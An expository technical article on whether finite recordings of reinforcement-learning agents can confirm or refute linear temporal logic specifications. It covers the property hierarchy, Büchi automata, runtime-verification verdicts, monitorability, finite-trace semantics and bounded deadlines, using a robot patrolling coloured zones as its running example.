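# Judging from finite runs whether reinforcement-learning agents satisfy temporal-logic specifications

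## What does it mean for an agent to satisfy a temporal-logic specification?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot's controller, by letting it act in an environment and rewarding the outcomes its designers want. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating how a system should behave over time, for example that it should eventually reach one place or never enter another. Amir Pnueli introduced LTL to computer science in the late 1970s for specifying and verifying concurrent programs, and received the 1996 Turing Award for it, as Esparza, Rubio and Sickert recount in *Efficient Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* (2023). Reinforcement learning researchers later adopted it, largely because reward functions are hard to get right. LTL can easily express standard control problems. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang,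 Littman and Carbin (2021) use G up for balancing a pole on a cart (the pole is always up), F goal for getting a car to its goal (eventually the goal), and FG up for swinging up a pendulum (eventually the pendulum is up and stays up).

Each of these formulas is true or false of an infinite run, but people who test a trained agent watch it for a limited time. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) write in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* that the behaviour is still infinite and only the observation is finite. The phrase "the agent satisfies the specification" covers several different claims, and what a finite observation can show depends on which claim is meant.

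### From a robot's path to a trace

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. The agent acts according to a policy, which maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. Running the policy produces a trajectory, an infinite sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, ….

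LTL formulas are built from atomic propositions rather than coordinates or joint angles. An atomic proposition is a simple statement about a state, such as "the robot is in the blue zone". A labelling function L maps each state to the set of propositions true in that state. Applying L to every state of a trajectory gives its trace, L(s₀) L(s₁) L(s₂) …, and the formula is true or false of that trace.

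The running example comes from Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, a method for training one agent to follow many different LTL instructions. A robot drives around a flat area with coloured zones in it, and the instruction is

GF blue ∧ GF green ∧ G ¬yellow

or, in words: visit blue again and again, visit green again and again, and never enter yellow. Formulas of this shape are in current use. Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRLBench*, a benchmark for such agents, include a version that forbids magenta as well as yellow.

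Here are the first ten steps of one possible trace, with ∅ for a step on bare floor:

∅, {blue}, {blue}, ∅, {green}, {green}, ∅, {blue}, ∅, {green}, …

The trace holds much less information than the trajectory. It leaves out speed, heading, and everything that happened between time steps. In SpecRLBench, the environment checks the robot's position against the zones at each step, so if a robot clipped the corner of a yellow zone between two checks, yellow would not appear in its trace and the crossing would not count as a violation of the formula.

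### What the operators mean on an endless trace

LTL builds formulas from propositions with the ordinary connectives (¬ for not, ∧ for and, ∨ for or, → for if–then) and a few temporal operators. Write w for a trace w₀ w₁ w₂ … and w[i…] for what remains of it from step i on. Then:

- a proposition a holds of w if a belongs to w₀, the label of the present step;
- X φ ("next") holds if φ holds of w[1…];
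- φ U ψ ("until") holds if there is some step j at which ψ holds of w[j…], and φ holds of w[i…] for every i before j;
- F φ ("eventually") is short for true U φ, so φ holds from some step, now or later;
- G φ ("always") is short for ¬F¬φ, so φ holds from every step.

"Until" comes with a promise: φ U ψ is false if ψ never arrives, however long φ lasts.

Nesting two operators changes the meaning, and the order matters. GF blue means that from every step on there is still a blue step to come, so blue occurs infinitely often. FG blue means that from some step on, every step is blue. A robot that shuttles forever between a blue zone and a non-blue zone satisfies GF blue but violates FG blue. The negation of GF blue is FG ¬blue, so to violate GF blue the robot has to stop visiting blue permanently.

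When a robot halts, the convention in program verification is to extend its trace by repeating the last state forever. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats programs that terminate this way. A robot that parks in green for good therefore has a trace ending in {green}, {green}, {green} …, and GF blue is false of it. A recording that stops because the test episode ran out of time is different, because the robot would have kept moving and the recording doesn't show where.

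### Kinds of property

Since the late 1970s, computer scientists have classified specifications by how a run can fulfil or break them. The table gives one formula for each class that matters here.

| Class | Formula | What it requires of the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | G ¬yellow | It never enters yellow |
| Guarantee | F blue | It enters blue at least once |
| Recurrence | GF blue | It is in blue infinitely often |
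| Persistence | FG green | From some step on it stays in green for ever |
| Response | G(blue → F green) | After every visit to blue it gets to green sooner or later |
| Liveness | GF blue ∧ GF green | Something that always remains possible, whatever has happened so far |

*A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) defines four of the classes using sets of finite traces. Given any such set, for example the traces whose last step is blue, the classes differ in how many prefixes (finite first parts) of an endless trace must belong to it. A safety property requires all of them to belong, which in this example gives G blue. A guarantee property requires at least one (F blue), a recurrence property requires infinitely many (GF blue), and a persistence property requires all but finitely many (FG blue).

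Response formulas fit the same scheme. An infinite trace satisfies G(blue → F green) exactly when it has infinitely many prefixes in which every visit to blue has been followed by green, so response belongs to the recurrence class. SpecRLBench lists GF blue ∧ G(blue → F green) with a ban on yellow and magenta as a response task, and GF blue ∧ GF green with the same ban as a recurrence task, but the two formulas are equivalent. If blue keeps occurring and green follows each time, green keeps occurring too, and if green keeps occurring, it follows every blue.

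The distinction between safety and liveness is older, and Alpern and Schneider formally defined liveness. Every violation of a safety property becomes irreversible at an identifiable point. Once the robot is in yellow, for example, nothing it does later will make G ¬yellow true. Any finite run can be continued in a way that satisfies a liveness property, but the continuation may be any sequence of labels, including those that this robot in this room could never produce. If the motor burns out at step 50 on bare floor, the run violates GF blue because the robot will not reach blue again, but no finite part of the trace contradicts the formula.

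F blue and GF blue are both liveness properties, and no finite run can refute either of them. The shared label is misleading, though, because a finite run can confirm only F blue. Once the robot enters blue, F blue is true of the entire endless run, whatever follows. No finite number of visits establishes GF blue, because the robot could stay away from then on. Alpern and Schneider noted that the "good thing" in a liveness property need not be a single event and may be an infinite collection of them. Manna and Pnueli built their hierarchy partly to separate "at least once" from "infinitely many times", which the label "liveness" groups together. This finer distinction is more useful for judging an agent from a recording, because it determines whether any first part of the run could be a good prefix (one that settles the formula as true) or a bad one (one that settles it as false).

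The running example is neither a safety property nor a liveness property. It is not a liveness property because no continuation can make up for a visit to yellow, and it is not a safety property because a robot that idles on bare floor forever violates it without any identifiable moment of failure. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Here the safety property is G ¬yellow and the liveness property is GF blue ∧ GF green. It helps to consider them separately because a recording can establish different things about each.

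A collection of 55 specification patterns that Dwyer and colleagues published in 1998 gives a rough indication of how common the awkward classes are in practice. *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*, a documentation page for Spot, a tool that translates LTL into automata, sorts the patterns by most precise class: 37 are safety properties, 12 are recurrence properties and only one is a guarantee. A finite run can therefore expose a violation of most requirements on that list, but there are hardly any that it can always confirm when they hold.

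### An automaton that keeps track

Checking a trace against the definition of an LTL formula means considering the whole infinite trace at once. A Büchi automaton instead reads the trace one label at a time. It has finitely many states, some of them accepting, and each label determines which moves between states are possible. The automaton accepts a trace if some sequence of possible moves visits accepting states infinitely often. Every LTL formula has a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the traces satisfying it.

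Three states are enough for GF blue ∧ GF green: "blue due", "green due" and "round complete", of which only the last is accepting. The automaton starts in "blue due" and stays there until it reads a label containing blue, which moves it to "green due". It stays there until it reads green, which moves it to "round complete". Its moves from "round complete" are the same as from "blue due": a blue label leads to "green due", and a bare-floor or green label leads to "blue due". If zones overlap and a single label contains both colours, the automaton goes from "blue due" or "round complete" to "round complete". The full specification requires a fourth state, "failed", which the automaton enters from any state on reading yellow and never leaves.

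On the ten steps given earlier the automaton moves like this:

| Step | Label | Automaton state after reading it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∅ | blue due |
| 1 | {blue} | green due |
| 2 | {blue} | green due |
| 3 | ∅ | green due |
| 4 | {green} | round complete |
| 5 | {green} | blue due |
| 6 | ∅ | blue due |
| 7 | {blue} | green due |
| 8 | ∅ | green due |
| 9 | {green} | round complete |

The table shows two accepting visits, one for each completed round. Staying in green at step 5 does not add another. Researchers often publish this count as a score for endless tasks, but it depends partly on the automaton. A trace that begins {green}, {blue} has reached both colours after two steps, but the automaton above has made no accepting visit by then because it requires blue first. An automaton that accepted the colours in either order would have made one. Both automata make infinitely many accepting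 visits on the same endless traces, but their counts after a finite number of steps can differ.

The automaton also gives the agent a memory. Suppose the robot is on bare floor halfway between the two zones. Where it should go next depends on which colour it visited last, so it needs both its position and the automaton state to decide, and these two are enough. The product MDP pairs every environment state with every automaton state. At each step, the environment changes state at random, with probabilities that depend on the agent's action, and the automaton changes state according to the current label. A memoryless policy on the product can therefore alternate between blue and green. Jackermeier and Abate run the automaton alongside the robot and update the automaton's state as labels come in, instead of constructing the whole product.

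The automaton above is deterministic, meaning that each label leaves it exactly one move. Every recurrence property has a deterministic Büchi automaton, but the persistence formula FG green has none, according to Spot's documentation. The labels read so far don't reveal the step from which green will last forever. Most recent work in reinforcement learning therefore uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata, whose only nondeterministic choices are jumps that read no label. For FG green, a jump leads to an accepting state where the run can stay only while every further label is green. In the product, the jump becomes an extra action, and a policy that takes it must keep the robot in green from then on. If the policy jumps too early, the automaton's run fails, even if the robot later settles in green and the trace satisfies the formula.

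### Three claims in one sentence

In its narrowest reading, "the agent satisfies the specification" means that a single trajectory τ, taken as a whole, satisfies the formula φ, which researchers write τ ⊨ φ. This reading involves no probability, because an infinite trajectory either satisfies the formula or violates it.

Papers on reinforcement learning usually mean something about the policy. The satisfaction probability of φ under a policy π is

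Pr(π ⊨ φ) = E[1(τ ⊨ φ)], with τ drawn by running π,

where 1(τ ⊨ φ) is 1 if the run satisfies φ and 0 if it does not. The expression is therefore the chance that an endless run of the policy satisfies the formula. In the product MDP it is the chance that some accepting state occurs infinitely often. Jackermeier and Abate use this definition, Guo and colleagues use it in SpecRLBench, and so does *PlatoLTL* (2026), another method for agents that follow many instructions. The number belongs to policy and environment together: put the same robot on a slippery floor and it changes.

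The satisfaction probability can also be very different from what a few good runs suggest. A robot with an independent 1 per cent chance of straying into yellow on each round trip completes ten rounds without straying about 90 per cent of the time, and a hundred about 37 per cent of the time. But its satisfaction probability is zero, because 0.99ⁿ approaches zero as the number of rounds n grows.

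Training also does not normally maximise the satisfaction probability. Jackermeier and Abate adapt a small example from Voloshin and colleagues in which the agent picks one of two actions. Action a always leads to a loop with an accepting visit every other step. Action b leads with probability 0.99 to a loop with an accepting visit at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. With a reward of 1 per accepting visit and the usual discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less, a has value 1/(1−γ²) and b has value 0.99/(1−γ). Action b therefore has the higher value for any γ above roughly 0.01, although only a is certain to satisfy the formula. Discounting only at accepting visits, and not at the steps between them, fixes this. Jackermeier and Abate still discount every step in their main experiments because they also want agents that return to accepting states quickly, and they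 acknowledge that the result need not maximise the satisfaction probability. That seems a reasonable engineering choice, but it means that a well-trained agent may not be the one with the highest satisfaction probability.

The most demanding reading requires a high probability of success from every starting position. Definitions differ in how they treat the start. Yang and colleagues fix one initial state as part of the MDP, and *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) likewise defines the probability from a given initial state. Jackermeier and Abate draw the start at random, so their figure is an average over starts. An average of 0.95 might mean that the robot succeeds with probability 0.95 from every start, or that it always succeeds from 95 per cent of starts and never from the rest, perhaps because in those layouts blue lies behind a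 band of yellow. The average therefore doesn't show that the probability is high from every start. In SpecRLBench, which places the zones afresh in every episode, "every start" includes every layout.

Program verification has traditionally required more than satisfaction with probability one. Manna and Pnueli, and Alpern and Schneider, count a program as having a property only if every one of its executions has it. For example, a robot might toss a fair coin before each round and set out for blue only on heads. If it never fails on the way, it will visit blue infinitely often with probability one. But a run in which the coin comes up tails forever is also possible, and that run violates GF blue.

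A demonstration, meaning a recorded or plotted run of a trained agent offered as evidence, is direct evidence only about the observed part of that run. The ten steps in the table show that the run satisfies F blue, that the robot was outside yellow at every step from 0 to 9, and that it completed two rounds. We need a further premise about the policy or the environment to infer whether the robot completes a third round, what the same policy would do on another attempt, or how it would perform from the far side of the yellow zone.

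## What can the first steps of a run prove or refute?

Whether a recording settles a formula depends on whether some continuation of the run could still reverse the answer. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, a paper that dates back to 2001, made this test precise. Take a formula φ and a finite prefix u:

- u is a good prefix for φ if every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ;
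- u is a bad prefix for φ if no infinite continuation of u satisfies φ.

Once a prefix is good or bad, it remains so however the run continues. Kupferman and Vardi were interested in model checking, which exhaustively searches a system's model for violations. Finding a finite bad prefix is easier than finding an endless bad cycle, and it gives the engineer a finite error trace to read.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, applied the same two notions to running systems whose inner workings may be unknown. Their logic, LTL3, keeps the syntax of LTL and gives every finite prefix one of three verdicts:

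The verdict [u ⊨ φ] for a finite run u is true if u is a good prefix for φ, meaning that every infinite continuation of u satisfies φ. It is false if u is a bad prefix for φ, meaning that no infinite continuation does, and unknown otherwise.

They argue that using only two truth values would mislead. For example, ¬yellow U blue requires the robot to reach blue and to stay out of yellow until then. If it reaches blue first, the formula is true whatever follows, and if it reaches yellow first, the formula is false whatever follows. While it has reached neither colour, the next step could still make the formula true or false, and a forced verdict of "true" or "false" would hide that. Their own example, which has the same form, is that a C++ program must not start a thread before it has finished initialising.

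Because the definition covers every possible sequence of labels, the verdicts "true" and "false" hold whatever the robot's physics, but the verdict can be "unknown" even when the physics already determines the outcome. In *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019) warn that a physical system may already be unable to avoid a violation by the time a monitor detects one. For example, a robot sliding towards yellow too fast to brake has so far produced only bare-floor labels, so the LTL3 verdict on G ¬yellow stays "unknown" until the robot crosses the edge.

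### Five formulas, tested by continuation

A prefix is not good if even one continuation violates the specification, and it is not bad if even one continuation satisfies it.

A finite prefix can prove **F blue** but cannot refute it. Any prefix that contains a blue label is good. A prefix without one is neither good nor bad, because the run will violate the formula if the agent stays on bare floor forever and satisfy it if the agent takes a single blue step.

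**G ¬yellow** is the opposite case, since a finite run can refute it but not confirm it. Any prefix that contains a yellow label is bad. After a prefix with no yellow label, the run could still violate the formula by reaching yellow or satisfy it by staying on bare floor for ever. Abate and colleagues point out that the monitor for a formula of the form "always a" has no state that outputs "true".

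A finite run can neither confirm nor refute **GF blue**, because any prefix, even one with a thousand visits to blue, can be followed by blue forever, which satisfies the formula, or by bare floor forever, which violates it. A thousand visits do confirm the guarantee property "at least a thousand visits". But GF blue is the conjunction of "at least n visits" for every n, and a finite run confirms only finitely many of these properties. Amjad and colleagues use this list to show that infinitely many properties, each of which a finite run can confirm, may together form one that no finite run can settle.

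The first steps of a run can neither confirm nor refute **FG blue**, as the same two continuations show. A robot that has sat in blue for an hour may still leave for good, and one that has never been there may still settle in it. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues give essentially this argument in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) for the requirement that an event occur only finitely often. Replacing the first million labels of an endless trace with any others would not change the truth value of GF blue or FG blue.

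A finite prefix also can't confirm or refute **G(a → F b)**, which requires every request a to be answered by b. The prefix does matter if the run continues over bare floor for ever, where neither a nor b holds. The formula then fails if the last request is still unanswered and holds if every request has been answered. But any prefix can be continued so that the formula holds or so that it fails. Continuing with {b} for ever satisfies the formula because it answers all outstanding requests and makes no new ones, while continuing with {a} for ever violates it because the new requests are never answered. Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, contrast this formula with a version that requires each answer within 5 time units. In that version, a prefix becomes bad once a request's deadline passes without an answer.

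### Verdicts on the parts and on the whole

The running example joins three formulas with "and", and the verdict on a conjunction can't always be worked out from the verdicts on its parts. A prefix confirms a conjunction exactly when it confirms every part, but it can refute a conjunction without refuting any part. For example, GF blue and FG ¬blue are each unknown after any prefix, yet they contradict each other, so their conjunction is false before the robot has moved.

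The verdict on a disjunction can't always be computed from the verdicts on its parts. Before the first step, F blue, F ¬blue and F ¬green are all unknown. Yet F blue ∨ F ¬blue is already true, because the first label will either contain blue or not, while F blue ∨ F ¬green is unknown, because a robot could stay in green for ever.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart concluded that LTL3 could have no compositional definition, one that builds a formula's meaning from the meanings of its parts. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor found one in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) by combining sets of traces instead of verdicts. They give each formula two sets, one of all finite or infinite traces that settle it as true and one of all those that settle it as false. For a disjunction, they take the union of the two "true" sets and add every finite prefix whose infinite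 continuations all lie in that union. This last step adds the empty prefix for F blue ∨ F ¬blue.

Amjad and colleagues proved that the resulting sets give exactly the verdicts of LTL3, and that the infinite traces in them are exactly those that satisfy or violate the formula in ordinary LTL. LTL3 is therefore better understood as another presentation of LTL than as a competing logic, with "unknown" marking the absence of a truth value. They extended the theory to monitorability in 2026. They checked all the proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies every step of a proof.

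### Progressing a formula through the trace

Formula progression is a practical way to compute these verdicts. After each label it rewrites the formula into what the rest of the run must satisfy. Write φ′ for the result of progressing φ through the current label. The rules are:

- a proposition becomes true if the label contains it, and false if not;
- X φ becomes φ;
- F φ becomes φ′ ∨ F φ;
- G φ becomes φ′ ∧ G φ;
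- φ U ψ becomes ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ φ U ψ);
- for ¬, ∧ and ∨, progress each part and keep the connective.

We can apply them to GF blue ∧ GF green ∧ G ¬yellow on the ten-step trace. The label at step 0 is ∅, so blue is false and F blue becomes false ∨ F blue, which is F blue. GF blue therefore becomes F blue ∧ GF blue, which simplifies to GF blue because GF blue implies F blue. GF green is unchanged for the same reason. In G ¬yellow, ¬yellow becomes true, which leaves G ¬yellow. The remaining requirement is the original formula.

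At step 1 the label is {blue}. F blue becomes true ∨ F blue, which simplifies to true, and GF blue becomes true ∧ GF blue, which simplifies to GF blue. The other two parts behave as before. The remaining eight steps go the same way, so after ten steps and two completed rounds, the formula left to satisfy is the same as at the start. A yellow label at any step would have made ¬yellow false, and with it G ¬yellow and the whole conjunction. Later labels cannot undo that, because false progresses to false.

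Progression does record achievements for some formulas. The table shows how two other formulas progress through the same trace, with R short for G(blue → F green).

| Step | Label | What remains of F blue ∧ F green | What remains of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∅ | F blue ∧ F green | R |
| 1 | {blue} | F green | F green ∧ R |
| 2 | {blue} | F green | F green ∧ R |
| 3 | ∅ | F green | F green ∧ R |
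| 4 | {green} | true | R |
| 5 | {green} | true | R |
| 6 | ∅ | true | R |
| 7 | {blue} | true | F green ∧ R |
| 8 | ∅ | true | F green ∧ R |
| 9 | {green} | true | R |

The request to reach each colour once is settled at step 4. The response formula R adds a requirement to visit green whenever the robot visits blue and drops that requirement at the next green, but R itself still applies after every step.

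Amjad and colleagues proved that a prefix is good exactly when the remaining formula is true of every trace, and bad exactly when it is true of none. Either case can be hard to recognise. Bauer and colleagues discuss a formula that, for the robot, would be G(¬yellow ∨ F false), which is equivalent to G ¬yellow because F false can never hold. After a yellow step, however, progression leaves F false ∧ G(¬yellow ∨ F false), and a checker that simplifies only by the laws of "and" and "or" will keep F false in the formula and never report the violation. Kupferman and Vardi call formulas like this pathologically safe and don't expect to see many in practice. A complete check translates the remaining formula and its negation into Büchi automata and tests whether either accepts no trace, but it is slow. The rewritten formula can also grow exponentially, though Amjad and colleagues cite two implementations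 in which simplifying at every step kept it manageable in most practical cases.

Bauer and colleagues do the most demanding computation in advance. They build one Büchi automaton for φ and another for ¬φ, and in each they mark the states from which it can still accept some continuation. A prefix is bad if it leads the automaton for φ to no marked state, and good if it leads the automaton for ¬φ to none. If it leads both automata to marked states, the verdict is unknown. They then combine the two automata into a monitor, a single deterministic machine with as few states as possible.

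The monitor for the running example has two states. It outputs "unknown" until the first yellow label and "false" from then on. It merges the Büchi automaton's states "blue due", "green due" and "round complete" into one, because a run can still satisfy the specification from each of them. The monitor for G ¬yellow alone is identical, so adding GF blue ∧ GF green to the ban on yellow does not change any definite verdict.

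### What a refutation can reach

The reason lies in Alpern and Schneider's division of every property into a safety part and a liveness part. The proof that this is always possible is short once we have bad prefixes. Let P be the set of traces that satisfy a specification, and define

- S, the traces that have no bad prefix for P;
- L, the traces that are in P or have a bad prefix for P.

A trace in both S and L has no bad prefix, so it can be in L only if it is in P. Conversely, a trace in P has no bad prefix, so it is in both S and L. Therefore, P = S ∩ L.

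S is a safety property, because any trace outside it has a prefix that is bad for P, and every continuation of that prefix is also outside S. L is a liveness property, because every finite prefix has a continuation in L. If some continuation of the prefix is in P, that continuation is also in L. If none is, the prefix is bad for P, so all its continuations are in L by definition.

In the running example, a prefix is bad exactly when it contains yellow, because after any prefix without yellow the robot could still alternate between blue and green forever. The safety part S is therefore G ¬yellow. The construction gives the liveness part L as (GF blue ∧ GF green) ∨ F yellow, which is weaker than the GF blue ∧ GF green given earlier. Both versions give the same specification when combined with G ¬yellow.

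A finite run can thus refute the running example only by entering yellow. No finite run can confirm the example, because the agent could always enter yellow next. Even if a fence made yellow unreachable, a finite run could neither prove nor refute GF blue or GF green.

Bauer and colleagues point out that if a monitor for a safety property outputs "unknown" forever, the infinite run satisfies the property. This gives a sound basis, in the limit, for the common intuition that a specification probably holds if nothing has gone wrong for a long time. For other specifications, the inference fails even with an infinite sequence of outputs. In the running example, the monitor outputs "unknown" at every step both for a robot that idles on bare floor forever and for one that shuttles successfully forever.

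### What "monitorable" means

Researchers in runtime verification, the checking of systems while they run, study which specifications are worth monitoring. To address this question, Bauer and colleagues define a third kind of prefix, the ugly prefix, which no finite extension can turn into a good or a bad one. After an ugly prefix the monitor might as well stop, because its output will always be "unknown". Not every undecided prefix is ugly. For ¬yellow U blue, both verdicts are still possible after three steps on bare floor. For X green ∨ GF blue, green at step 1 settles the formula as true, but any other label at that step makes the prefix ugly, because the verdict then depends only on GF blue.

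Bauer and colleagues call a formula monitorable if it has no ugly prefixes. Under this definition, GF blue is not monitorable because no prefix is good or bad for it, which makes even the empty prefix ugly.

GF blue ∧ G ¬yellow is monitorable. A prefix that contains yellow is already bad, and any other prefix becomes bad if one yellow step is added, so no prefix is ugly. The same argument covers the running example. In both cases, though, the only definite verdict a run can produce is "false". "Monitorable" means only that the run could still produce some definite verdict, so a successful run may never produce one, and no run that satisfies the running example does.

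The ban on yellow need not have anything to do with blue. Adding any prohibition that the robot could break at any time makes GF blue monitorable in this sense, without making it easier to find out whether blue recurs. A prohibition that expires doesn't have this effect, because GF blue ∧ X ¬yellow reduces to GF blue once step 1 has passed without yellow. Amjad and colleagues use the opposite trick in a counterexample. GF blue ∨ F yellow is monitorable because a yellow step would confirm it.

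Aceto and colleagues note that there is no generally accepted definition of monitorability. The main candidates, from weakest to strongest, are:

- *Some* prefix is good or bad. Dorosty, Faghih and Khamespanah (2019), in *Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock*, use this definition. Even this weak requirement excludes their example of a drone that must arrive at its destination and leave it infinitely often.
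- *Every* prefix has an extension that is good or bad. This is the definition of Bauer and colleagues.
- A monitor can report every violation, or it can report every satisfaction. Amara and colleagues use this definition, and only safety and guarantee properties meet it.
- A monitor can report every violation and every satisfaction. *Adventures in Monitorability* (2019) studies this requirement, which only properties that are both safety and guarantee properties meet. X green is one, because step 1 settles it either way.

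The running example is monitorable under the two weaker definitions but not under the two stronger ones, because no monitor can reach a verdict on a robot that idles forever or on one that succeeds. Aceto and colleagues use a similar specification, "failure never occurs and eventually success is reached", to show how much the definitions differ. They also show that the last definition depends on the assumption that runs never end. If a run may stop at any time, only trivial specifications meet it, because the robot might shut down before step 1.

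Terms for monitorability can also be confusing. A much-cited definition by Pnueli and Zaks can be read as referring to either "some prefix" or "every prefix", and *Towards Partial Monitoring* (2021) labels the two readings with ∃ and ∀. In *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025), "strongly monitorable" means that every prefix can still lead to a verdict, whereas Amjad and colleagues use "strong" only when every trace actually receives one. Readers can therefore learn little from a claim that a tool handles all monitorable specifications unless they know which definition its developers used.

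Many specifications can be neither proved nor refuted by any finite run. Bauer and colleagues generated monitors for the 97 usable LTL formulas among the real-world specifications behind the Dwyer patterns. For 43 of them (44 by another count in the same paper), the monitor had a single state that always outputs "unknown". That share is well above the share of recurrence properties in Spot's list of patterns (12 of 55), presumably because some patterns occur in many projects. One response to such cases has been to weaken what a verdict means. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart split "unknown" into two provisional verdicts that later steps may overturn.

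The table below gives the possible verdicts for one formula of each class. Other formulas in the same class can have different verdicts. For instance, X green ∨ GF blue is also a recurrence property, but a finite run can confirm it.

| Class | Example | Can a prefix confirm it? | Can a prefix refute it? | Monitorable as Bauer and colleagues define it? | Monitorable as Amara and colleagues define it? |
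|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both safety and guarantee | X green | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guarantee | F blue | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Safety | G ¬yellow | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recurrence | GF blue | No | No | No | No |
| Persistence | FG blue | No | No | No | No |
| Response | G(a → F b) | No | No | No | No |
| Safety combined with recurrence | GF blue ∧ GF green ∧ G ¬yellow | No | Yes, but only by a visit to yellow | Yes | No |

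## Can the specification be changed so that a finite run settles it?

No recording can confirm or refute GF blue, so people who test agents often check something else instead. They may read the formula as a statement about a run that ends, add a deadline, accept a provisional verdict or compute a numerical score. Each of these gives some answer after finitely many steps but changes the requirement, sometimes more than it appears to.

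### Reading the formula on a finite trace

The simplest change is to keep the formula but drop the assumption that the trace is infinite. De Giacomo and Vardi call this reading LTLf in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. It has the same syntax as LTL and suits fields such as planning and business-process management, where plans and processes end. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) still builds on their definition.

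A trace now has only steps 0 to n. F φ holds at step i if φ holds at some step from i to n, and G φ holds at step i if φ holds at every step from i to n. X φ is false at step n because there is no next step. Every formula is then either true or false on every finite trace. The results are intuitive for F blue and G ¬yellow, but much less so for formulas with nested operators.

GF a holds if, for every i from 0 to n, a holds at some step j from i to n. When i = n, j can only be n, so a must hold at step n. Conversely, if a holds at step n, then j = n works for every i. FG a holds if there is some i such that a holds at every step from i to n. Those steps always include n, so a must again hold there, and if it does, i = n is enough. Both formulas therefore mean "a holds at the last step". De Giacomo and Vardi conclude that nesting "eventually" and "always" directly inside each other is pointless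 in LTLf.

For the patrol, GF blue ∧ GF green now requires the last label to contain both colours. If the zones don't overlap, no finite trace satisfies the formula, however well the robot patrols. If they do overlap, a robot can satisfy it by idling and then driving into the overlap just in time for the last step.

Some formulas still work after the change. For example, G(blue → F green) still means that green follows every visit to blue before the trace ends. One can also require a fixed number of rounds. F(blue ∧ F(green ∧ F(blue ∧ F green))) requires two rounds but not a third. The ten-step trace satisfies it with blue at step 1, green at step 4, blue at step 7 and green at step 9. This formula is also a guarantee property in ordinary LTL, so those ten steps prove it however the run continues.

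### Runs that ended and runs that were cut off

Whether the LTLf verdict on GF blue makes sense depends on why the trace stops. The convention for programs that halt is to repeat the last label forever, which makes GF blue true exactly when that label contains blue. LTLf gives the same answer, so its verdict is correct for a robot that has stopped permanently, but it can be wrong for one that was halfway to blue when the episode timed out. Amjad and colleagues object on these grounds to monitoring with logics designed for completed traces.

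In *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths*, Eisner, Fisman and colleagues developed a logic for finite runs that may be incomplete, such as those that simulations and hardware resets produce. Its weak view treats whatever the run leaves unresolved as satisfied, and its strong view treats it as violated. The weak view therefore counts F blue as true of every cut-off run, and the strong view counts G ¬yellow as true of none. For GF blue, the weak view always gives "true" and the strong view always gives "false", so neither verdict depends on what the robot did.

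LTLf can also be applied to infinite runs. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) introduced LTLf+, which specifies how many prefixes of an infinite trace must satisfy an LTLf formula, following Manna and Pnueli's hierarchy. GF blue becomes "infinitely many prefixes end in blue". *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues, 2026) translates all of LTL into this form. The translation helps with computation because automata for finite traces are much easier to make deterministic and to minimise. Each prefix can be checked in finitely many steps, but GF blue still depends on infinitely many prefixes, so a finite run still cannot settle it.

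### Adding a deadline

Another option is to replace "again and again" with "at least once in every k steps". Write Fₖ blue for

blue ∨ X blue ∨ XX blue ∨ … (k terms),

which means that blue occurs at the present step or one of the next k − 1. The bounded version of GF blue is then G Fₖ blue.

The requirement that blue occur at least once in every k consecutive steps is a safety property. Once a trace has gone k consecutive steps without blue, no continuation can undo the violation, so the prefix that ends with those steps is bad. The same reasoning covers bounded response, which requires every request to be answered within a fixed number of steps.

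Suppose both colours must occur at least once in every k steps. In the ten-step trace, blue occurs at steps 1, 2 and 7, and green at steps 4, 5 and 9, so whether the trace meets this requirement depends on k.

- With k = 5, nothing has gone wrong. The longest stretch without blue is steps 3 to 6 and the longest without green is steps 0 to 3, each four steps long. The robot now has until step 12 to reach blue again and until step 14 to reach green.
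- With k = 4, the specification fails at step 3, before the robot has reached green for the first time. Steps 3 to 6 then break it again, this time for blue.

So the same behaviour either passes so far or has failed irreversibly, depending on one step's difference in the deadline.

With a deadline, a finite run can refute the specification but can't confirm it, because a robot that has met every deadline so far can still miss the next one. For a finite run to be able to do either, the specification must also cover only a fixed number of steps, for example "in the first N steps, every stretch of k steps contains blue and green". Any run of N steps settles this, and the trace above satisfies it for N = 10 and k = 5. But this specification doesn't cover what the robot does after step N, whereas GF was chosen to express a requirement that never ends.

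G Fₖ blue is also strictly stronger than GF blue. A robot that takes one step longer to return on each round visits blue infinitely often but eventually misses every fixed deadline, so a run can violate the bounded formula and still satisfy the original. Adding bounds can also make equivalent formulas differ. For example, GF blue ∧ G(blue → F green) is equivalent to GF blue ∧ GF green. But if blue must occur in every 5 steps and green must follow each blue within 5, up to 9 steps may pass without green.

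Ideally, k comes from the task. If the blue zone is a charger and a full battery lasts 200 steps, a robot that stays away for longer is useless, whatever it does in the limit. Travel time also sets a lower limit on k. If the trip between the zones takes at least 20 steps, a patrolling robot needs at least 40 to return to blue, so any smaller k rejects every patrolling robot. In a benchmark that draws a new layout for every episode, this limit changes each time, so a single k will be lax in some rooms and impossible to meet in others. Episode length matters too, because a run shorter than k can never expose a violation.

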